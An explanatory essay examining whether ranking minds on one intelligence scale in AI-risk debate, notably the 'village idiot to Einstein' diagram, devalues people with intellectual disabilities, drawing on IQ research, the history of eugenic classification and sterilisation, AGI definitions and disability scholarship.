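# Does ranking minds on one intelligence scale in AI-risk debate devalue people with intellectual disabilities?

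## Intelligence tests, intellectual disability and the history behind the dispute

A single intelligence scale ranks every mind as more intelligent than, less intelligent than, or equal to any other. Writers on AI risk, the chance that artificial intelligence will do large-scale harm, often rank animals, people and future machines this way to argue that machines will not stop at the human level. The best-known version is a diagram that places a "village idiot" close to Albert Einstein.

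The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres and a number of disability scholars object that this ranking carries ableist and eugenic assumptions. Ableism means treating disabled people as lesser, or treating typical ability as the standard of a good or full life. Cognitive ableism is the form that concerns intellectual ability. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who is born. Gebru and Torres, who make this objection in a paper on a group of movements they call TESCREAL, point out that some people who rank minds this way also want to raise human intelligence by genetic selection.

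Defenders of the scale, including many writers who use it, reply that it describes what minds can do, not what they are worth. Sprint times rank runners by speed, and nobody concludes that a slow runner's life matters less. Anyone warning about a machine far more capable than people also needs some way to describe that difference in capability.

How far the comparison with sprint times holds depends on what intelligence tests measure, and on what people have done with the results.

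### Intellectual disability as a diagnosis

Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability on three criteria: deficits in intellectual functions on individually administered tests, limits in adaptive functioning, and onset during the developmental period (Babiker, Sami and colleagues, 2025, *Types and Diagnosis of Childhood Intellectual Disabilities*). The American Psychiatric Association divides adaptive functioning, meaning the skills of everyday life, into conceptual skills such as reading and reasoning, social skills such as making and keeping friends, and practical skills such as personal care and managing money. Onset typically comes before 18, though the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) sets the limit at 22 because brain development continues into the twenties.

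An IQ of around 70 to 75 indicates a significant intellectual limitation, but the American Psychiatric Association no longer requires a particular score to diagnose intellectual disability. The person must also score about two standard deviations below the population norm on a measure of adaptive skills. A woman with an IQ of 68 who holds a job, runs her own household and has no marked difficulty in daily life would not meet the criteria. An estimated 1% to 3% of people have an intellectual disability, and about 85% of them have the mild form.

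The severity of intellectual disability used to depend on IQ. In the most common scheme, which *Crystallized and fluid intelligence of university students with intellectual disability* reproduces, a score of 55 to 75 counted as mild, 40 to 55 as moderate, 25 to 40 as severe and anything below 25 as profound. The 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, kept these four labels but based them on adaptive functioning, or everyday skills, as the textbook chapter *Intellectual Disability* describes. According to *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence*, nobody can infer a person's everyday skills from their intellectual level.

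Intelligence tests also work least well for the people whose place on the scale is in dispute. *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour* gives floor effects as one reason why intellectual functioning is hard to assess in people with severe or profound disability. If two people fail every item on a test, the result cannot show whether they differ, or how far either falls below the level of the easiest item.

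### What IQ and *g* measure

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published the first intelligence test in 1905. It gave each child a mental age, the age at which an average child passes the same tasks. Later testers divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of six had an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 75. Modern tests have dropped the quotient and kept the name. They compare a person's raw score *x* with the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of a norm group of the same age:

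IQ = 100 + 15 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

An IQ score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, and roughly 2% of people score lower. About 68% score between 85 and 115.

An IQ score is a person's position relative to a population. It has no unit, as the educational psychologist Edward Thorndike, a champion of testing, admitted in 1918 (quoted in Stetler, 2025, *Trumpian "Common Sense" and the History of IQ Tests*). So someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. No norm group includes mice, people and machines, so AI-risk writers need a measure other than IQ to place all three on a single line.

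Among people, intelligence test scores help predict later outcomes. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at 11 and national examination results at 16. Scores at 11 still correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. A 15-point advantage in youth is associated with a 20–25% lower risk of death and of many illnesses over the following decades. This last figure describes groups, and the correlation between childhood scores and mortality is only about 0.15 to 0.2, too weak to predict much about any one person.

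Psychologists usually explain such findings in terms of *g*, the general factor of intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. *g* is a statistical summary of those correlations. To compute it, researchers find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests all correlate at one third, that sum captures (1 + 9 × ⅓) / 10, or 40%, of the total variation. John Carroll found a similar share when he reanalysed more than 400 sets of real test data. The rest of the variation comes from narrower abilities, skills particular to one test and measurement error.

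Researchers have not settled what produces the correlations. Spearman's followers take *g* to reflect a general mental ability that affects performance on everything. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, argue that no such ability exists. On their account, each test item draws on several mental processes, no single process is used in every item, and tests correlate because the sets of processes overlap. *g* would then be a result of test performance and not its cause, just as a decathlon total is the result of ten events. Deary and colleagues call *g* a replicable finding whose meaning nobody knows, and add that it is "far from being all that matters".

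Under either account, a psychologist can rank people by *g*, with some error. But psychologists derive *g* from differences among human test-takers, so extending the ranking to a chimpanzee or a computer requires a further argument.

### How "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" became grades

People ranked minds on a single scale before intelligence tests existed. A nineteenth-century report, *On the Causes of Idiocy*, sorted its subjects into "Pure Idiots, Fools, and Simpletons" and described the most extreme case as a human form "so much below even insects, and so little above a sensitive plant". By 1894 the British asylum doctor G. E. Shuttleworth, in *The Educational Treatment of Idiots, Imbeciles, and Feeble-Minded Children*, was using three terms that would soon become grades. But the boundaries depended on the physician, so one doctor could classify a person as an idiot and another could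 classify the same person as an imbecile.

Binet and Simon had meant their test to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Henry Goddard, director of research at a training school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, translated it in 1908 and saw in it a way to fix the boundaries. He tried it on 400 Vineland children and proposed bands of mental age, which the American professional association adopted in 1910. An idiot had a mental age of up to two years, an imbecile three to seven, and a moron eight to twelve. (Goddard (1914), in *Feeble-Mindedness*, prints the last band as "from seven to twelve"; later accounts start it at eight, which removes the overlap.)

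"Moron" was coined from a Greek word for foolish. American institutions already used "feeble-minded" for all their residents, so the association's committee needed another name for the highest grade. In *The New Classification (Tentative) of the Feeble-Minded*, an editorial in the association's journal, Rogers (1910) asked only for a term that is "simple and presents no intrinsic objection to its use". He also warned that untrained testers and charlatans might misuse the testing method.

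The new grade widened the category considerably. The historian Wendy Kline explains in the Eugenics Archive that Goddard feared people in this grade most because they could pass for normal, marry and have children. In 1911 he published results for 2,000 public-school pupils and concluded that 18% were feeble-minded. He recommended separate classes for them, and Stetler traces the segregated special education of the following decades to this proposal. By 1930 testers had examined more than nine million Americans with the Binet scale.

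### Sterilisation and killing

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for what he called the science of improving stock. Wilson, in *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences*, distinguishes positive eugenics, which aims to increase desirable traits in the next generation, from negative eugenics, which aims to reduce undesirable ones. Compulsory sterilisation was the main tool of negative eugenics. Indiana enacted the first effective American sterilisation law in 1907, and more than 30 states had one by the mid-1930s.

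These statutes adopted clinical labels. "Feeblemindedness" was the most frequent ground for sterilisation in American and Canadian law, and "imbecility" and "idiocy" were also grounds. By Wilson's count, about 70% of the traits in the laws concerned cognitive ability or mental health. From the 1920s, officials widely used intelligence tests to select children as candidates for sterilisation. Indiana passed its law a year before Goddard's translation appeared, so the tests did not create the policy, but they gave officials a quick way to choose people and a scientific reason for the choice.

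In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's forced sterilization law by eight votes to one. Virginia had confined a young woman, Carrie Buck, in a state institution and labelled her, her mother and her small daughter feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the majority opinion that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." According to the biographical article *Henry Herbert Goddard (1866–1957)*, one of the state's witnesses cited Goddard's 1912 book on the "Kallikaks", a family whose poverty and crime Goddard blamed on heredity.

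Nazi Germany went furthest. It sterilised about 400,000 disabled people under a 1933 law, and at the start of the Second World War it began killing them in a programme known as Action T4, whose gas chambers became a model for those of the Holocaust. T4 staff had gassed about 70,000 people by August 1941. Killings by starvation and lethal drugs continued until the end of the war, and historians put the total number of disabled people killed at 250,000 or more.

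Goddard came to doubt the grades. When army psychologists tested American recruits during the First World War, 45% scored a mental age below 13, which made them feeble-minded by definition. Yet many of these men plainly managed their lives without trouble. By the end of the 1920s Goddard had decided that such people were no menace, and that society should train them for suitable work and let them have children. But Oregon allowed forced sterilisation until 1981, and West Virginia kept its sterilisation statute until 2013.

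Official usage dropped the three words slowly. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1959 replaced "idiot", "imbecile" and "feeble-minded" with degrees of "subnormality". In the same year, the American association issued a manual that graded "mental retardation" instead. That phrase also became an insult. The association took the name AAIDD in 2007, Rosa's Law, a federal statute, substituted "intellectual disability" in 2010, and DSM-5 adopted the term in 2013. German usage changed more slowly. *From feeblemindedness to intellectual deficiency* recounts that the 1986 German edition of the international disease classification still listed degrees of *Schwachsinn*, or feeblemindedness.

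### Three senses of "devalue"

Critics who cite this history and defenders who disown it can both be right, because "devalue" has several meanings. A ranking can devalue people expressively, by conveying that some of them are worth less; inferentially, by resting on reasoning that implies they are worth less, whatever the speaker believes; or practically, by leading to worse treatment of them.

A driver who shouts "moron" at a stranger for missing a turn expressively devalues people with intellectual disabilities, because the insult works only if people take low intelligence to be shameful. A critic can support a charge of this kind by pointing to the words, their usual connotations and how hearers understand them, especially hearers with intellectual disabilities. Neutral wording counts against the charge, as does a plain statement of equal worth that the rest of the text supports. Good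 intentions alone do not settle it, since "moron" became an insult even though Rogers's committee chose it as an unobjectionable technical term.

A man who defends eating pigs on the ground that they cannot do algebra devalues people in the inferential sense, because his premise also covers the many people who cannot do algebra, even though he isn't thinking of them. To test a charge of this kind, one can write out the argument in full and check whether its conclusion depends on the premise that worth rises with intelligence. If it doesn't, the charge fails.

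Goddard's 1914 book shows how quickly a ranking of ability can lead to a judgment of worth. He begins from the hypothesis that there are "all grades of intelligence from practically none up to that of the genius", which ranks only ability. A page later he imagines a line below which a person "is not desirable or useful in any environment". To get from the hypothesis to that remark, Goddard had to add the idea that people are desirable so far as they are useful.

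Practical devaluing can happen without an insult or a bad argument. A kind teacher may send a boy to a separate class because of his score, and the boy may learn less there. In 1969 a US presidential committee described the "6-hour retarded child", who counted as disabled at school from nine to three because of an IQ score but might get along perfectly well at home. The relevant evidence compares how people fare in school, in court or in their neighbours' opinion with and without the ranking. If they fared the same or better with it, that would count against the charge.

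A diagnosis of intellectual disability can expose someone to involuntary commitment, but it can also bring services and income, as *The 12th Edition of the AAIDD Diagnostic and Terminology Manual* notes, and since 2002 it has protected Americans from execution. Stetler, whose daughter has Down syndrome, said in (Un)Hidden's *She has a right to learn stuff* that she could not simply refuse the IQ test because refusing would put her daughter's education plan and later services at risk.

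Evidence that talk alone changes how people with intellectual disabilities are treated is harder to find. The nearest parallel is the expressivist objection to prenatal screening, which holds that ending pregnancies because of a diagnosis such as Down syndrome expresses a negative view of people with the condition. Philosophers have long debated the objection, but Wilson observes that researchers have not adequately explored whether the practice changes anyone's attitudes. Similar research would be needed to show that a diagram or an essay changes attitudes, for example an experiment that measures readers' attitudes before and after they see it.

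A statement about someone's intelligence can imply nothing about their worth and still contribute to their mistreatment. A doctor who tells a mother that her son's IQ is 55 reports a measurement without judging his worth. In Virginia in 1930, the same report about a young man in a state institution could help to get him sterilised.

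## The "village idiot to Einstein" diagram

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, used to draw this diagram in lectures. In May 2008 he published it in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. The essay contains three versions, each a labeled horizontal line.

The first line runs from "Village Idiot" on the left to "Einstein" on the right. Yudkowsky presents it as the scale people use in everyday life, where they deal only with other people. The second line, Yudkowsky's own, adds a mouse and a chimp. All four labels sit near the left end, and the rest of the line is unmarked. The third line spaces its labels evenly and includes an average human, a college professor and a "transhuman", a person improved by technology. Yudkowsky rejects this version, which his colleague Carl Shulman had noticed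 was implied by how some academics talk.

His argument for the second line is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are probably "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs. One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that a mouse has those three parts too, so the list alone would put the mouse next to Einstein. Evolutionary time is better evidence, since the differences between chimpanzees and humans took far longer to evolve than the differences among humans.

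The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture. He had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized computers, and Einstein did not look exceptional next to them. Yudkowsky also admitted that fiction is not evidence.

Anna Salamon, commenting on the essay, found a better explanation. A scale of intelligence could measure how much design work it takes to build a mind, or what that mind can accomplish. The gap between chimp and human is obviously far larger than any gap between humans on the first scale, but Hofstadter may be right about the second, because Einstein solved problems that most people cannot follow. Yudkowsky granted that his spacing was less obvious on the second scale, but said he was interested in whatever produces accomplishments,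 not in the accomplishments themselves. If one copy of Einstein spent his life in an asylum and another was free to do physics, only the second would accomplish anything, although their minds were the same.

### What the diagram is for

In a chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that there is no special reason for an AI climbing the scale to "halt forever exactly on the human dot", and the diagram illustrates this. People treat Einstein as the top of the scale because they have never met anything more intelligent.

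The diagram can support the claim that there is a great deal of room above the most intelligent human, and the separate claim that a machine will cross the human range quickly because the range is short. The second claim does not follow from the first, and the line has no time axis, but later versions of the diagram present the two as one.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, Bostrom said that "the train doesn't stop at humanville station." He described AI reaching the level of a mouse after many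 years of work, then a chimpanzee after many more, then a village idiot, and passing the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later."

The blogger Tim Urban brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The AI Revolution* (2015). Kottke's summary, *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), describes an AI at village-idiot level that starts improving its own intelligence. Once it reaches Einstein's level, it is better at this work, so its next improvement is larger, and the cycle continues. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that Urban's two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in about a decade. He also corrected some details. Urban had imagined a machine becoming "170,000 times more intelligent than a human" within 90 minutes, and Muehlhauser pointed out that learning often means waiting for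 slow events in the outside world. The figure also requires a unit of intelligence, which IQ does not provide.

### Whom the label covers

Gebru, Torres and disability scholars criticise the ranking of minds in general. None of them appears to have criticised this diagram specifically, though its label is easy to criticise. "Idiot" was a common insult long before Goddard made it the lowest of his grades. The village idiot is a stock comic figure whom the whole village considers stupid, and the phrase is funny only to people who think low intelligence is shameful. By that standard, the label devalues people through what it expresses, and the essay never says that the village idiot's life matters as much as Einstein's.

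Yudkowsky could have made his argument without the phrase. The blogger Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) first restates the argument with an "average Joe" in place of the village idiot, and the argument loses very little. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), where they explain why "idiot savant" is offensive and why many autistic people object even to its replacement, "savant syndrome". Yet in 2025 people on both sides of a dispute about language models were still using "village idiot" to name a level for machines to reach.

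Some commenters on Overcoming Bias took the label "village idiot" as permission to demean. One wrote that enough mutations produce "a low-grade moron". Another described a baboon that had worked as a railway signalman in the nineteenth century and doubted that the village idiot could do the job. Yudkowsky wrote neither remark, and we can infer little about readers in general from a few comments, but they are the kind of evidence needed to support the charge that the label expresses disrespect.

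It is less clear whom the label "village idiot" refers to. If it means an idiot in Goddard's sense, an adult with a mental age of two or less, the labels may be in the wrong order. Some people with profound intellectual disability cannot do many things that a chimpanzee can, so the village idiot might belong to the chimp's left. A reader of Overcoming Bias similarly objected that human intelligence ranges far below that of an average chimp or mouse.

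A popular question-and-answer page by Alexander, reposted as *What is superintelligence?* (2016), implies a milder meaning of "village idiot". It describes hypothetical computers that gain two points a year on an IQ-like scale and match the village idiot in 2050, average humans in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. At that rate, if the average is 100, the village idiot scores 60 and Einstein 200. About four people in a thousand have an IQ below 60. Someone who scores 60 may have an intellectual disability, depending on their everyday skills.

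Yudkowsky's village idiot may not have a disability. In his reply to Salamon, the village idiot works as a janitor, and a man who holds down a job and looks after himself would probably not meet the criteria for intellectual disability. This reading keeps the labels in order, but only by starting the human range above people with severe and profound disabilities, which leaves them off the line. Leaving them out is not a claim that they are worth less, but it does treat typical ability as the standard for being human, which is part of what critics mean by ableism.

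The charge against the diagram's reasoning is much weaker. The argument is that all human brains share nearly the same design, that nothing about this design marks an upper limit, and that a machine could therefore go well beyond it. None of these steps is about people's worth. If anything, the argument makes people look more equal, because it shrinks the difference between the most and least intelligent person in a village to almost nothing. At least one reader disliked it for that reason and blamed "political correctness" for the idea that humans are roughly equal in intelligence.

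In the same reply, Yudkowsky extended this point by imagining a virus that killed so many people with high IQs that the average fell by a full standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, he wrote, and some of them would be people who in our world would have managed a McDonald's. In a society of much less intelligent people, the village idiot might be the bright child who reads books during break. On this view, whether someone is "the stupid one" depends largely on whom they grow up with.

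But the moral he drew from the story was that "your intelligence is the most important fact about you". He was comparing people with lions, and he meant that thinking is what gives humans their power. This is reasonable as a claim about a species, but applied to individuals it devalues anyone whose disability leaves them with little of that power. Defending equality by saying that the differences in intelligence between people are small is also risky, because they might turn out to be large. A person with an IQ of 50 has the same worth whether or not Hofstadter was right about where to put Einstein on the scale.

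### Whether minds have a single order

The diagram also assumes that minds can be ranked on a single line. If they can't, the scale doesn't describe ability accurately, which weakens the defence that it merely describes what minds can do.

Suppose Ada scores 90 out of 100 on abstract problems and 40 on understanding other people, while Ben scores 50 and 70. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. If abstract problems make up 70% of the total, Ada wins by 75 to 56. If they make up 30%, Ben wins by 64 to 55. The order flips when the weight on abstract problems passes three sevenths, or about 43%, and nobody can work out the correct weight from the scores alone. If Ada had beaten Ben on both tests, she would rank higher whatever the weights.

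Where minds fall on the diagram depends on which abilities count most. A reader of Overcoming Bias worked through three weightings. If building complex theories counts most, Einstein is far to the right and the average person is near the chimp and the mouse, which is Hofstadter's picture. If language counts most, Einstein and the average person are close together and the chimp is well behind, which is Yudkowsky's picture. If recognising objects by sight counts most, Einstein, the average person and the chimp are all close together.

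The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the best-known attempt to reduce any mind to one number. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, such as a person, a mouse or a program. Each μ is an environment, a set of rules that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Chess is one example. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

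The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves that weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this rule to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as people do when they continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 rather than 58, which a more complicated formula would give.

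The choice greatly affects how systems rank. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off in the past scores higher because it learns a little in almost every environment. Someone who cared most about difficult tasks would rank Deep Blue higher.

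The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and they expect this number to be small for any reasonable language. But a ten-bit change would multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Since no program can calculate K in general, nobody can work out the exact score of a mouse or Einstein. The formula shows that a single intelligence scale is possible, but it doesn't rule out other reasonable scales. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different abilities a fundamental problem.

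Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the problem has no solution. They accept a similar definition of intelligence, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in many environments. But the number of possible goals and environments is huge, and there is no neutral way to list them or decide how much each one counts. A system that scores 3.56 on one model will score very differently on another that is about equally plausible. People tend to choose tasks that people are good at, but a dolphin could choose echolocation, at which humans would score very badly.

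This is less of a problem for IQ tests among humans, because people's scores on different tests correlate, so moderate changes in the weights affect the ranking less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this pattern extends to other species or to machines. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others. But the diagram needs a common scale for comparing humans with other species and machines, where the evidence for such a scale is weakest.

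The best reply is that a rough scale can still be useful. One commenter on Overcoming Bias accepted that any measure of intelligence is an arbitrary weighted average, but argued that abilities are correlated strongly enough to rank humans above chimps and chimps above mice. Humans are not better than chimpanzees at everything, but they decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. A machine that was better than people at science, planning and persuasion would have a similar advantage over us, even if it was worse at catching a ball. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a small concession to this view when they say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

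This reply is good enough for a warning about powerful machines, but it is much weaker for comparisons in which each side is better at something. A chimpanzee might solve more puzzles to get food than a woman with a profound intellectual disability, while she responds to her sister's voice and to songs she knows. Which of them is "more intelligent" depends on how much weight each ability gets, and the case for a rough scale of power gives no reason to prefer one weighting over another.

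### Language models and the human range

Even if everyone accepted the order of the labels, they could still disagree about the spacing. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (5 points versus 2).

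Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw data that the researcher Katja Grace collected on how fast machines improve. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If the human range were as short as the diagram shows, the programs should have crossed it much faster.

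He considered several explanations. Harmful mutations might make some people much worse at a task without making the task easier to automate. A machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average stays in the human range for a long time. The range of human ability might also be very wide. Alexander imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On that scale, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein makes up most of the distance from mouse to Einstein.

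Language models revived the argument. In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the idea of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that crossing it had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also thought models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

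His reply started a dispute about what the diagram had claimed. Some of his defenders said it was about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's, which slow progress below that level could not disprove. Critics answered that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once expected AI to go from barely capable of intellectual work to overpowering humanity within months at most, and that much of their early thinking depended on this expectation. Yudkowsky then explained that he had conceded only the point about time.

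Other participants questioned whether language models were a fair test. These models learn from human writing, which may bring them to a roughly human level quickly but slow their progress after that. They also know far more than any person, and this could hide weaker reasoning. A model that beats Einstein at some tasks but fails at others that the village idiot finds easy has no single position on the line, so there may be no date on which it passed either of them.

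The concession counts against Bostrom's version, in which a machine passes from village idiot to Ed Witten in a few moments, because language models spent years between those two levels. The claim that machines need not stop at the human level does not depend on how quickly they reach it.

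## Human intelligence as the mark of a full mind

Anyone who says that a machine has reached the human level has to choose which humans to compare it with. Researchers call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly that it has a human breadth of ability. Psychologists had studied general intelligence for more than a century before AI researchers began arguing over whether language models had it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the AI debate largely ignored their work. Two influential papers are exceptions. In both, the idea of intelligence comes from human testing, which raises the question of what the papers imply about people who would score low.

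### Definitions that borrow from human testing

In March 2023 a Microsoft team argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. For a definition of intelligence, the team cited a 1994 *Wall Street Journal* editorial with 52 signatories. The editorial describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience.

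The citation drew protest because the editorial also made claims about race and IQ. Its signatories were defending *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about IQ and American society. They wrote that black and Hispanic Americans have somewhat lower average scores than white Americans and that genes might explain part of the gap, a view scientists now consider discredited. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at the institute Gebru founded, read parts of the editorial aloud on their podcast, and Bender called the passage flat-out racism (Bender and Hanna, 2023, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*).

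This objection is more to the editorial as a source than to its definition of intelligence. Someone can agree that reasoning and planning are parts of intelligence and reject everything the editorial claimed about race. The signatories wrote that their findings neither dictated nor ruled out any social policy, which is a version of the defence that AI-risk writers use today. But Bender also made a point that applies to disability. She said that people use IQ to rank each other by intelligence, and that AI researchers then try to place computers in the same ranking.

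*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this in ten areas drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The areas are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each area is worth 10%, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

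Most people would not score 100% either. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the mathematics section includes calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say a full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, not just anyone with a college degree. A deaf professor who could do none of the hearing tasks would lose 10% for that area and a little more for auditory working memory, and score below 90%.

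A woman with Down syndrome might read simple texts, be unable to do algebra and remember her niece's birthday party in detail. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, so she would beat it on memory and lose on mathematics. Her total might well be lower than GPT-5's, but that depends on weighting the abilities equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many possible choices. They also warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

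Hendrycks and colleagues define a kind of machine, so strictly speaking their definition does not apply to people with intellectual disabilities. But they also call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". If every human is an example, general intelligence does not require a score of 100%. If it does require 100%, most humans don't have it, and people with intellectual disabilities are among those furthest from it. The definition works best as a target for machines, and read that way, it does not make anyone's humanity depend on a score.

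There are also good reasons to set the target high. AI-risk writers want to know when machines will match the people who run laboratories and design weapons, and comparing machines with a less capable person would not show this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this definition highly for stating its reference group precisely. The post *a bad definition of agi* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-risk writers, criticizes the definition as anthropocentric because it uses theories of human minds to decide where human-like intelligence begins and ends.

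### The case disability scholars make

Rua Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University, makes the broadest charge. In the 2025 book *Disabling Intelligences*, Williams writes that eugenics separated worthy from unworthy life, and that "the project of AI is producing a separation between worthy and unworthy minds." (Quinn (2026) quotes the passage in a review, also titled *Disabling Intelligences*.)

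Williams does not mean that AI developers say this openly. The book's main concept is "metaeugenics", the cultural norms and ideals that push people to conform and that people come to apply to themselves. In one example from Williams's teaching, Williams encouraged a student to trust their own voice instead of using AI-generated text, but the student kept using AI and became less open about it. In another review titled *Disabling Intelligences*, Riffer connects this with a widespread feeling of not being "enough" without technological help.

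In the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, Williams describes a study of how computer science students reason about ethics. The students did not seem to recognise disabled people as a vulnerable group. When automated decisions led to disabled people's deaths, the students either overlooked the deaths or considered them inevitable and unremarkable. This is evidence of a disregard that could lead to worse treatment. But the study was about decision-making software, as are many of the book's examples, such as the AI that insurers use. The study does not show that ranking minds on a scale caused the students' attitude.

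Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cripping AI* that AGI research relies on a narrow idea of intelligence. ("Crip" is a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed, and "cripping" a field means exposing its assumptions about which bodies and minds are normal.) Researchers compare models with "human baselines", the scores of human test-takers. These comparisons favour skills such as mathematics and fluent English, and risk overlooking forms of intelligence that matter to many disabled people, including communication by gaze and gesture.

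The argument is strongest in their three case studies, which are about deafness, blindness and stuttering. A speech test underestimates a man who stutters because it measures his fluency instead of his thinking. Better tests would correct that mistake and some of those made about people with intellectual disabilities, who are often underestimated. But some people would show very limited reasoning and memory on any fair test. If the only objection to the ranking is that it misses hidden intelligence, that objection does not help them.

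Moura (2024), a disability policy researcher, also discusses fluency in *To Regulate Artificial Intelligence Effectively, We Need to Confront Ableism*. Moura asks what it means that we more readily believe that a computer can communicate than that a person who communicates atypically can. People routinely assume that someone who cannot speak has no thoughts to express, and they are often suspicious of people who communicate with a device or a letter board. Yet many readers took ChatGPT's polished paragraphs as a sign of intelligence.

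Suspicion is sometimes justified, as in controlled tests of "facilitated communication", where a helper supports a disabled person's hand as they type. Researchers found that the helper was choosing the words. But Moura's comparison shows a real inconsistency with practical consequences. A doctor who assumes that a non-speaking patient has nothing to say will not ask where it hurts. Moura also thought that chatbots merely mimic intelligence, but the point about non-speaking people holds even if that is wrong.

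### Whether a definition can be neutral

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that no definition of intelligence is purely descriptive. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophical term for one that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act cruel, for example, describes it as causing suffering and also condemns it. Someone who calls behaviour intelligent is likewise saying that it is good in some way, so anyone who writes an intelligence test has to decide which behaviour is worth counting.

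These decisions vary widely between definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield emphasises the flexibility people need to wash, find their way around their neighbourhood, bring up children and manage a household budget.

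The choice of standard matters for people with intellectual disabilities. Summerfield's list is close to what clinicians call adaptive functioning, which they now use to grade the severity of intellectual disability. A woman who struggles with algebra but runs her own home would do much better on his standard than on that of Hendrycks and colleagues. She might do worst on OpenAI's, especially if she works in a sheltered workshop that pays her a fraction of the minimum wage.

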